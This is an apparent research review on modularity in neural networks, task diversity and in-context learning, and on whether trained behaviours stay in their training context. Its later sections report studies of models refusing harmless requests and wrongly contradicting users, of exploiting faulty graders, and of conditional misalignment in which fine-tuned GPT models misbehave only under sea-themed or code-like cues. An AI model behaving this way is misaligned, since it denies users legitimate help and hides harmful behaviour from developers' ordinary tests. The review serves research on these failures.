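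| Part disabled | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing is right half the time on this task, so even a perfect separation would score only about 0.37. Disabling the remainder lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so they also share some parts of the network.

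### Building blocks that several tasks share

Much of this research uses recurrent networks, which feed their activity back in at each step and so can hold information over time. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained one on 20 related tasks from neuroscience, such as reporting the direction of a stimulus after a delay. Its units formed clusters, and silencing a cluster worsened performance on all the tasks that needed a particular computation but not on the others.

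Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked for the cause in similar networks trained on up to 15 tasks. A dynamical motif is a recurring pattern of activity that carries out one computation. One example is a ring of stable states, one for each direction. Activity settles at one point on the ring and stays there after the stimulus ends, so the network stores the direction.

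One of their networks learned to respond in the remembered direction on one task and in the opposite direction on another, and it used the same ring for both. An input identifying the task changed where the activity went while the stimulus was on, and from then on the position on the ring represented the response direction. Networks nearly ten times larger still shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

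The tasks shared a motif when they required the same computation. Two categorisation tasks stored their categories in the same pair of stable states. A task requiring a delayed response away from a stimulus appeared to share no motif with one requiring an immediate response towards it. Silencing one cluster impaired performance only on tasks with a delayed response. The separable parts of these networks therefore correspond to steps within tasks, such as remembering or categorising, more than to whole tasks.

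Yang and colleagues found clear clusters only with some activation functions, the formulas that turn a unit's input into its output. With tanh, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, most units took part in many tasks. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that tanh networks also have clusters, but that the clusters do not line up with individual units.

### Separate directions instead of separate neurons

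Saha and colleagues tested that idea by disabling combinations of units. If h is the list of activity levels in a layer, they look for a matrix Q that rearranges it into three blocks,

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest),

where the first two blocks serve tasks A and B. They define three levels of modularity by what Q may do. At the unit level it may only reorder the neurons, so each neuron goes to one block. At the orthogonal level it may rotate the whole space of activity. At the linear level it may also stretch and skew the space, within limits that keep the change reversible.

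Suppose the quiz task needs a quantity a, the tutoring task needs a quantity b, and two neurons carry a + b and a − b. Deleting either neuron harms both tasks. But the neurons' sum depends only on a and their difference only on b. These two directions are at right angles, so a rotation can separate the tasks. If the neurons instead carry a + b and b, their difference gives a and the second neuron gives b. These directions are not at right angles, so separating the tasks takes a more general linear map than a rotation.

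The main experiment used networks of 256 units trained on 11 tasks, which reached over 95% accuracy on each. It compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. With softplus, an activation function whose values are always positive, 74% of the units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, compared with 30% with tanh. The researchers trained Q so that a simple readout could perform each task from its own block. They then ran the full network on 500 new trials per task, disabling one block at every time step.

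| What Q may do | Index with softplus | Index with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Assign each unit to a task by its activity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotate the activity | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Apply a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, silencing the units that seemed to belong to one task harmed the other so much that the index was zero. A search for a better assignment of units raised the index only to 0.08. The rotation and the linear map revealed a separation that no assignment of units had shown.

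Related tasks did not separate at any level. When the two tasks were choosing the stronger stimulus with and without a delay between the stimuli, the best linear result was 0.05 with softplus and 0.00 with tanh. The results were almost the same when the second task added a cue about which kind of stimulus to attend to. This fits the shared motifs that Driscoll and colleagues found. But if one task contains all of another, the index could miss a separate part of the network for the extra step. Damage to the part that performs the simpler task would harm both tasks, so there would be no double dissociation.

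The motion-and-colour networks also show that evidence without ablation can mislead, because researchers can read information from a network's activity in a form the network doesn't rely on. For each task, the researchers found the single direction in the network's activity that best predicted the strength of the motion or colour signal. These directions accounted for 77% and 76% of the variation, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

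### Two adders for the same sum

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) study individual weights instead of activity. They train a network, freeze its weights and learn a mask for one task. The mask keeps or removes each weight by multiplying it by 1 or 0. Each weight starts with a 90% chance of being kept. Training then favours masks that keep few weights while the network still performs the task well, which removes the weights the task does not need. Inverting the finished mask removes the weights the task used and keeps the others.

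"Are Neural Nets Modular?" (Csordás et al., 2021) tests networks for specialisation, where different functions use different weights, and reuse, where the same function uses the same weights wherever the network needs it. The networks mostly showed specialisation without reuse.

To test for specialisation, the researchers trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, with an input that named the operation. The two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in between. When a mask kept only the weights needed for one operation, a feedforward network, which passes information straight from input to output, tended to perform that operation even when the input named the other. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

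The test for reuse asked for two additions, a + b and c + d, each with its own input and output units. A single adder could have served both. Inverted masks showed that the networks had learned two:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those used for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those used for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those used for a + b | 2% | 100% |
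| LSTM | Those used for c + d | 99% | 2% |

This is a double dissociation between two copies of the same operation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing data from different places into a shared component is difficult for networks, because the same weights must both move and transform the data. In their experiments, sharing depended more on whether tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same computation.

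That could help explain why Driscoll and colleagues found so much reuse, since all their tasks arrived through the same channels. Language models also receive every task as tokens, which may encourage sharing. Common channels would not guarantee sharing, though, because addition and multiplication also had them and still separated in the middle layers.

Another experiment bears on whether a network learns a rule or a collection of cases. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to translate all kinds of commands, such as "jump twice", into moves. They then fitted masks to restricted sets of commands, one of which included "jump" only on its own. In the LSTM, that mask removed almost half the output weights for the jump move, and performance on commands that combined "jump" with other words fell sharply. If the network applied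 one rule to every verb, it should not have needed extra weights for those combinations.

### Making weights costly

Training can itself encourage separation between tasks. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 units to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same pair of binary numbers. They added an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and pushes many weights to zero.

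They then disabled each weight in turn and recorded how much each answer changed. For each rule, they selected the quarter of the weights in each layer with the largest effects. A modularity score measured how concentrated the selected weights' effects were on single rules. Without the penalty, the median score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.28 at the end of training. With a strong penalty it reached 0.88, while the first layer remained largely shared across rules. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without removing them, produced larger and less selective groups of weights.

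The researchers could also recombine the groups without retraining. They computed a(a + b) by passing a and the addition group's output to the multiplication group. With stronger penalties, the recombined groups matched or beat the original network's accuracy on that rule. Success in a new arrangement is better evidence that a group is a usable component than selectivity alone.

However, the network gave all five answers at once, each through its own output units. This design favoured specialisation near the output, and the network did not need to recognise a task from a cue. The groups were also far from exclusive. When training gave extra weight to ab or a(a + b), for example, each group's relative accuracy was only 16–19 percentage points higher on its own rule than on the others. The measure counts individual binary digits, so random guesses would get about half of them right.

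### One agent with several targets

*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) applies masks to two agents trained by reinforcement learning, one in a simulated underwater vehicle and one in a simple grid world. The vehicle had to find a crab, a shell or an octopus, and the other agent had to collect objects of one of four colours. Each target had its own input, which was switched on when the agent should seek it. For each target, the researchers learned a mask that kept the network's estimates of each action's value while using as few weights as possible.

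| | Grid world | Underwater |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that the masks removed for every target | 12.8% | 33.4% |
| Of the remaining weights, share used for all targets | 96.8% | 98.2% |
| Of the remaining weights, share specific to one target | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Of the target-specific weights, share attached to the target inputs | 81% | 85% |

The way Liu and colleagues encoded the targets makes much of the result in the last row inevitable. When the vehicle is looking for a crab, the shell input is zero, so the weights on that input have no effect and a mask can drop them without changing the output. Liu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the target inputs are important for telling tasks apart, but the rest of the network is more informative. Apart from the connections to the target inputs, only about 0.3% of the weights in use in the grid world, and 0.2% in the underwater network,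 were specific to one target.

The grid world provides the better evidence, because the underwater agent had learned a poor policy that performed about equally on every target. In the grid world, the masks for red and purple preserved performance on their own colours, and masks generally did worse on other colours, although the mask for blue was less reliable. A weak penalty on the number of weights would also keep some that a task didn't need, which would exaggerate the sharing. Even so, the grid-world agent could seek different targets using almost entirely the same weights, as one would expect of a goal-conditioned policy.

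### Shared and separate parts in language models

Saha and colleagues also asked whether grammar and meaning occupy separate directions in three language models with between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained Q on pairs of sentences with the same meaning or grammatical structure, then used each block of activity to search for the sentence most similar to a given one.

In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the three models, assigning whole units to grammar or meaning did not separate the two on the strictest version of the test, which counted only the closest match. A general linear map did separate them. With it, the meaning block found the grammatical match only about 5% as often as the grammar block did, and the grammar block found the paraphrase about 21% as often as the meaning block did.

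The abstract describes this as dissociation under ablation, but the language experiments measured retrieval, not whether disabling a block changes what the model writes. The motion-and-colour result shows why that difference matters. Grammar and meaning are also aspects of every sentence, unlike mathematics and chat, which are separate tasks with different rewards.

The coding-model experiments by Sen Sharma and colleagues came closer to a causal test of shared circuits. Head outputs copied from a Python task also worked in a C++ one, so the model must use some of the same circuits for both languages. The overlap between the experts' weights in *To Mix or To Merge* is weaker evidence, because the paper compared five separate models and did not test what the shared weights do.

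There is also evidence of separation in language models. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, which found that language and vision models often divide a task into subtasks and handle them with modular subnetworks. Together, these results make it unlikely that a language model uses the same circuits for everything or a completely separate set for each task. They don't show how much circuitry mathematics, chat and tool use share in a single model trained on all three. To measure that, researchers would have to find the components each domain needs and disable them in that model.

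### Whether the method creates the modules

Training a mask or linear map to separate two tasks might create a separation that the original network lacked. Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training, and pruning research reviewed by Liu and colleagues suggests that this choice can produce effective subnetworks. Good performance under a mask is therefore weak evidence that the intact network used the same subnetwork. Inverting the mask gives stronger evidence, because it removes those weights and tests whether the network fails at that task but can still perform another.

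Saha and colleagues ran several controls on their linear maps. In ten motion-and-colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts averaged 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.01. The method also found no double dissociation between an image's content and its category, as expected, because the content determines the category. These results make it unlikely that the maps are flexible enough to produce a false separation between any two functions.

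The index of 0.47 for the tanh networks may still be optimistic, because it is the highest across all the block sizes and limits on stretching that the researchers tried. The search for a linear map also started from the best rotation, which gave the more flexible method an advantage. The rise from 0.37 to 0.47 is therefore less convincing than the gap between either figure and the zero for individual units.

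Scale is a greater limitation. The ablation and mask experiments used networks far smaller than current language models, and most of those networks were trained on correct answers instead of rewards. Large models may have more room for separate components, but they are also trained on far more tasks that could share a component.

### From separate parts to separate aims

Even a clean double dissociation would not show what a system is trying to achieve. The networks with two adders used separate parts for the same operation, while the grid-world agent used nearly the same parts to seek four different targets. A double dissociation between quiz and tutoring answers would therefore not distinguish a bundle of habits from a reward-seeker or a goal-conditioned policy, since all three can use task-specific components.

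To get evidence about aims, researchers would need an ablation that removes a preference but spares the abilities it directs. The maze study came close when its edits reduced the network's pursuit of cheese without similarly reducing its pursuit of the corner, but that network was trained on a single task. In a language model, researchers could use mathematics prompts to find a component whose removal stops the model from exploiting a faulty grader, then test whether the removal also stops the exploitation in chat and tool use. If it did, a common motive would be more likely. They would also have to check that the model could still describe the grader's mistakes when asked, because they might have removed only its ability to notice them.

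## When does a mixture produce a general method?

According to the compression argument, with enough tasks, one general procedure takes less room than a separate rule for each. The clearest tests use tasks simple enough for researchers to know in advance what the best stored rules and the best general procedure would each predict. One such task is linear regression, fitting a straight-line relation to noisy data.

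### Two ways to answer the same prompt

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul et al., 2023) trained transformers to do regression from examples in the prompt. Each task is a hidden vector w of D numbers. A prompt contains pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector of the same length and y is w·x plus random noise with variance σ². The network predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it. The prompt doesn't identify the task, so the network has to infer it from the examples.

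Before training, the researchers draw M task vectors from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Every training prompt uses one of these vectors, so M measures the diversity of the mixture. After training, they test the network on those M tasks and on newly drawn ones.

One way to estimate w is to average the M stored vectors, weighted by how well each fits the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ · w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

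No other method has a lower expected error on the training mixture, because this one uses exact knowledge of which tasks the mixture contains. The alternative is ridge regression,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression stores no tasks. It fits the examples directly, with a slight pull towards zero, and it is the best estimate when any vector from the normal distribution could come up.

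In an invented example with D = 1, each task is a single slope. Suppose the stored slopes are 1 and 2, and σ² is 0.25. The prompt contains noiseless examples at x = 1 and x = 2, and the model must predict y at x = 3.

| Task behind the prompt | Examples (x, y) | Correct answer | Stored-task average | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, slope 2 | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 6 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| New, slope −1 | (1, −1), (2, −2) | −3 | 3.00 | −2.86 |

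On the stored task, the average is almost exactly right and ridge regression is slightly off. On the new task, the average is close to slope 1, the better of its two options, but even the sign is wrong. More examples would shift more of the weight onto slope 1, whereas the ridge estimate would move closer to −1.

### Where the switch happens

The main experiments used D = 8, up to 16 examples per prompt, σ² = 0.25 and an eight-layer transformer built like GPT-2. With up to about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, the transformer had nearly the same error on those tasks as the stored-task average, and it did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, its error moved away from that of the stored-task average and towards that of ridge regression.

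Raventós and colleagues found a sharper boundary within this gradual change by giving the network more prompts per task while keeping M fixed. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra training encouraged memorising, as might be expected, but above it the extra training brought the network closer to ridge regression. At 2¹⁵ tasks, the network did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks midway between two training tasks.

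We would not expect this from the joint objective, whose optimum for this mixture is the stored-task average. Above the threshold, the network does well on new tasks partly because it falls short of the best possible training score. Blurred memory of the stored tasks does not explain the result. When the researchers replaced each stored vector with a cloud of nearby ones, using the cloud size that worked best on new tasks, the network still outperformed this blurred version at moderate diversity.

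The general method can reduce accuracy on the training tasks, by an amount that depends on the learner. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) kept the number of training prompts at 1.2 million and raised the number of tasks from 24 to 192. A kernel learner, which works with fixed features of the data, improved on unseen tasks but got worse on the training tasks. A learner that develops its own features mainly improved on unseen tasks.

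### Why a network gives up its stored tasks

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, explain how a general method can need surprisingly few tasks. They analyse a stripped-down attention layer whose prediction depends on one matrix of about d² learned numbers, where d is the dimension of the problem. The matrix multiplies a summary of the examples, chiefly the average of y·x, and the same matrix serves every task. If k is the number of training tasks and κ = k/d, then with long prompts and plentiful training data the extra error on new tasks is

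(1 − κ) · c when κ < 1, and 0 when κ > 1,

where c is a positive constant that depends on the noise and on the amount of training data relative to prompt length. Fewer than d task vectors leave some directions uncovered, and a matrix fitted to them can be wrong in those directions. Once the tasks cover every direction, the matrix works for new tasks too. The stored-task average, by contrast, needs a stored vector close to any task that might arise, so the number it needs grows exponentially with d.

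In the transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues, the threshold number of tasks grew with dimension roughly as this theory predicts, from about 2¹⁴ in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. But the thresholds were far higher than predicted. In 8 dimensions, κ = 1 would mean 8 tasks, while the observed threshold was about 16,000. The simplified layer also cannot compute the exponential weights in the stored-task formula. It therefore helps explain what a general method requires more than why a full transformer, which could memorise, ends up with one.

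Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, address that second question by setting loss against complexity. They describe the network's predictions as a blend of the two methods. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − C,

where ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the training loss, C is its extra complexity, and α and γ are constants fitted to the network's behaviour. A third constant, inside C, sets how heavily complexity counts. The researchers estimate complexity by running ordinary compression software on the code and data for each method. A program for ridge regression has the same length for any number of tasks, while the memorising program has to include all M vectors.

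Early in training the first term is small, so the simpler general method dominates. As N grows, the lower loss from memorising counts for more, and the network can switch back. Setting η to zero gives the time of that switch:

N* = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling C would make the switch take four times as long. Adding tasks also brings the two methods' predictions closer together, which shrinks ΔL and delays the switch further. With enough tasks, the network would stay general throughout any training run a developer could afford.

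The equation, with only three fitted constants, explained on average 97% of the variation in the regression networks' predictions, and it did about as well on two other families of tasks. This is strong evidence for the shape of the trade-off. The evidence that complexity causes it is weaker because, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge, compressed file size is only a rough measure of how hard a computation is for a transformer to learn.

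The two groups disagree about whether generality lasts. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network for four times as long and found the same threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drifted towards memorising even at high diversity, though their task was different. Their networks had to guess the contents of urns from the balls drawn so far.

### A race and a shortage of room

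*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these accounts. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before. Each task is one table of these probabilities. They found one circuit that counts which symbols followed the current one earlier in the prompt, a method that works for any table. Another identifies which stored table produced the sequence and retrieves it. When the researchers copied the second circuit's record of the task from one sequence into another, the network predicted the next symbol from the wrong table.

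There were two thresholds. The lower one, at about 94 tables, depends on whether the general circuit or the memorising one predicts well first, because that circuit then gets most of the later updates, which holds back the other. The general circuit takes about the same time to form however many tables there are, while memorising takes longer when there are more tables. At 94 tables, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either learned the general method early or had not learned it after 50,000 steps.

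Gibson and colleagues estimate the upper threshold at about 7,000 tables. Between the two thresholds, networks learn the general method first because it is quicker to learn, but eventually memorise the tables if training continues. Above the upper threshold, they should keep the general method indefinitely, probably because they lack the capacity to memorise every table. The compression argument relies on this shortage of capacity, so it explains only the upper threshold.

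When Gibson and colleagues gave the network the true identity of the task, the lower threshold rose about tenfold. Regression prompts don't identify the task, but prompts in a language model's training mixture often do, like the line "Answer with a number only" in the quiz. If the effect carries over to language models, clear context cues make stored, task-specific behaviour easier to learn and raise the number of tasks needed for a general method.

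Other changes also move the point at which networks switch:

| Change | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many dimensions | Threshold roughly doubles | Raventós and colleagues |
| Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | Threshold falls, but so does accuracy | Raventós and colleagues |
| Four layers instead of eight, and half the width | Threshold falls to between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks | Raventós and colleagues |
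| Wider feedforward layers | More memorising | Wurgaft and colleagues |
| Slower learning in the general circuit only | Lower threshold roughly doubles | Gibson and colleagues |

A larger network has room to store more solutions, so it may need more tasks before training replaces them with a general method. This weakens the case for expecting large language models to be general because they train on so much. The effect of size may level off, though, since widening the embeddings of the eight-layer regression network did not change its threshold.

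These experiments also test only a narrow kind of new task, drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied both the number of training tasks and how widely they spread in direction. With many tasks but a narrow spread, transformers learned a method that solved new tasks within the training range but failed outside it. They succeeded outside it only once the spread reached an angle of about 120°, whatever the dimension of the problem or the depth of the network.

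### More environments for language models

In RL for language models, the nearest equivalent of M is the number of environments, each of which supplies problems and a way to grade the answers. For *RLVE* (2025), Zeng, Ivison and colleagues built 400 environments, with tasks such as sorting lists, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. They trained four language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, keeping all other conditions the same. They then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments that none of the models had trained on.

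Each larger collection produced better results on the unseen environments for all four models. A single environment can generate an unlimited number of problems, so the gain came from the greater variety of problems, not their number. The researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 environments after it had stopped improving on its original RL data. Its average over six benchmarks of mathematics, code and logic rose by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 points from continuing the original training with more than three times the computing power. This second comparison is harder to interpret, because the new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model, and the original data already covered mathematics, code, logic, science and instruction following.

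In these environments, the model gives one answer at a time. *EnvFactory* (2026) is closer to agent work because its environments require a model to use software tools over several turns. It trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 50, 75 and 85 environments, and scores on a separate multi-turn test of tool use rose with each increase. They rose less from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75, which *EnvFactory* describes as diminishing returns. But the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, so a smaller gain was to be expected.

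Variety can also make up for quantity. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained Llama3.1-8B on either 25,000 real programming-contest problems or 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments. The synthetic set led to better results on mathematics tests, which neither set targeted. The sets also differ in other ways, so the number of environments may not be the whole cause.

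None of these experiments found a threshold like the one in regression, and they could hardly have done so. Raventós and colleagues could compare each prediction with two known formulas, but nobody has such formulas for Sudoku or office software. When a model's score on unseen environments rises, it may have learned a more general way of reasoning. It may instead have a larger stock of specific techniques, one of which happens to suit the new problem, since 256 puzzles are more likely than four to include something similar to the test.

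What varies between environments also matters. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of "environment scaling" for three different practices: collecting more attempts at a fixed set of tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with new rules. It argues that agents' performance often collapses when the rules change. The evidence from regression suggests that only the third practice would produce a method that works under new rules.

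### A general method for what?

Together, the experiments support the compression argument's claim about method. Networks replace stored solutions with a general procedure when the mixture is diverse enough, even when storing solutions would score better in training. But the outcome also depends on the network's size, the length of training and whether prompts reveal the task.

Applying the threshold to a real mixture requires deciding what counts as one task. A developer's list may contain a few dozen tasks if each grader defines one, but many thousands if each mathematics problem does. Regression tasks are also interchangeable members of one family, unlike mathematics and chat. A model could easily pass the threshold within mathematics and learn a general way to solve equations, while keeping separate habits for chat.

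The regression results don't settle whether training produces one objective or many. Both formulas minimise the same expected squared error and differ only in which tasks they treat as possible, so a network can change from one to the other without changing its objective. Ridge regression also takes its target from the prompt, as a goal-conditioned policy does, so the same calculation gives a rising line for one set of examples and a falling line for another.

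The environments in *RLVE* cannot separate the aim of solving the problem from the aim of scoring well either, because a program checks each answer and a correct solution is nearly always the way to score well. Grading errors could separate the two aims, and task labels may matter there too. If prompts clearly signal which error applies, a model should find it easier to learn a separate exception for each error, so it would take more kinds of error to favour a general model of the grader.

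## Do behaviours stay in the context that trained them?

If training on many tasks produces context-specific policies, each behaviour should appear mainly on prompts similar to those it was trained on. If a behaviour instead spreads to contexts where training never rewarded it, it has leaked. Three investigations published in 2026 looked for both outcomes in language models and found that a single model can show both.

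### Habits tied to accidents of the data

Developers assemble the data for post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, from separate datasets that each teach a particular skill or manner. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models also learn accidental features of each dataset and use them to choose a behaviour. For example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the question "Is 5+8=13?" with "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13."

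The researchers built a tool called SURF to search for such failures. It needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial systems. A user describes a type of failure, such as contradicting a true statement, and the search proceeds in rounds:

1. A language model writes about 360 prompts. Each combines up to five features, such as being in Russian or asking for a yes or no.
2. The target model answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
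3. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts so far. It weights each feature by the total score of the kept prompts that contain it.
4. The next round picks features in proportion to these weights.

The table shows what percentage of the search's 75 final prompts produced a failure. Tülu 3 is an open model that the research institute Ai2 built on Llama 3.1.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Analysis that ignores the user's needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
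|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

The table shows that every model has such failures, but it is a poor guide to how often users meet them, because the search looks for failures and keeps the worst. With typical settings of 15 parallel searches and 5 to 15 rounds each, the search tries between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts. Seventy-five failures would be less than 0.3% of the smaller number.

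The failures are repeatable, however. The researchers reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. In most of the nine experiments, the models still failed tens of per cent of the time. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) made failures in Claude models much rarer but did not eliminate them.

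Haiku's arithmetic shows how much can depend on wording. Murray and colleagues asked about another sum in dozens of ways, 20 times each:

| Question | Share of answers that rejected the sum |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is this true: 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5=7? Please confirm. | 95% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |

In the earlier table of predictions, only context-triggered behaviour and a kludge of separate motives allow a harmless rewording to reverse the answer. A system aiming for a high score would gain nothing by contradicting itself, and a goal-conditioned one should do better when the user asks it to confirm the sum. But this case is weak evidence against Ruthenis's view, because a one-line answer leaves little room for planning, and he expects quick habits to survive on familiar tasks even in a system with a unified goal. Murray and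 colleagues could not inspect Anthropic's training data, so they could not establish which examples taught Haiku to contradict people.

### From a failure back to its dataset

They could look for the cause in Tülu 3 because Ai2 published its training data. Their second tool, TURF, uses a language model to write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. It then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups by meaning. Given a failure, TURF selects the features of the response that best explain what went wrong and finds the 1,000 closest descriptions of training responses. It then counts how often the corresponding prompts fall into each group. The suspected trigger is the feature of the failing prompt whose group comes up most often.

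Tülu 3 sometimes responded with code to language questions written in formal English. TURF linked this to elaborate vocabulary, which appeared in the prompts behind 831 of the 1,000 matches. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset.

Tülu 3 also learned an accidental association between LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and a Python library it cannot run. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts used LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and about 65% of the answers used the library. When the researchers added LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it made up the library's output and often got it wrong. The habit persisted through a later stage of RL on mathematics. A system that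 had learned to pursue a high score should have dropped it, since LaTeX in a prompt doesn't make an invented output more likely to be correct.

These links are correlations, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models on altered data. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts taught Tülu 3 to challenge users' mistakes. Around 250 of these prompts asked about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also rejected true claims in this format, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the false-invention prompts or adding questions about real inventions with correct answers reduced these denials. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

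Removing the rest of the 11,000 prompts also made the model less likely to reject true inventions. Most of those prompts did not use the invention format, so their effect on invention questions is a case of leakage. The dataset made the model more ready to contradict people in general, and the invention questions made it especially likely to do so in that format.

In another experiment, the researchers varied how often a stock phrase appeared in the training data. Tülu 3 tends to end answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", which appears in 93% of the training answers to such problems. Models trained on the same problems without the phrase never used it. When an intermediate share of the training answers contained the phrase, models used it at intermediate rates. The fine-tuning data therefore caused the habit, and the models learned roughly how often the phrase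 appeared in answers to these problems.

Neither a larger model nor later training reliably removes such habits. The habits that Murray and colleagues compared appeared in the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3. Later stages of training, including RL, strengthened some habits and weakened others in ways they could not predict. Their tests covered only single questions, and they did not repeat the full RL stage in the retraining experiments.

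### Misbehaviour behind a cue

Cues can also control more serious behaviour. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on many unrelated subjects. A model that learns to write insecure code, for instance, may also give dangerous medical advice and praise Nazis. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that mixing harmless examples into the training data can appear to prevent this while leaving a model that still misbehaves when a particular cue is present.

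Researchers generated recipes for 3,000 fish or seafood dishes and 3,000 other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% fish recipes. In these mixtures, every fish recipe included something poisonous and all the others were safe. The researchers then asked the models eight questions unrelated to cooking, each in an ordinary version and a sea-themed version.

When fish recipes made up 20% of its training data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the question was about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when it was about choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so a developer who used only ordinary tests would have found nothing wrong.

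The same kind of mixture contained the behaviour well in another model but less well in GPT-4.1. Even when fish recipes made up only 10% of the mixture, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions, and these answers became more common as that share rose.

The team also mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data, which differs from code in format as well as subject. They asked the same eight questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with this prompt, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate with the prompt only to 25.0%,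 so the prompt affected the rate far more than the share of insecure code did.

Training on chat data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o's rate under the code-like prompt fell to 0.41%, which was still about ten times its rate without the prompt.

The context-triggered view predicts this strong dependence on cues, but the behaviour the cue triggers is broader than a simple habit. A habit of poisoning fish recipes would not affect advice to a bored person on a boat. The cue is better described as changing the character the model adopts, which then misbehaves on many subjects. A goal-conditioned system could do something similar if it used the context to infer what sort of assistant to be.

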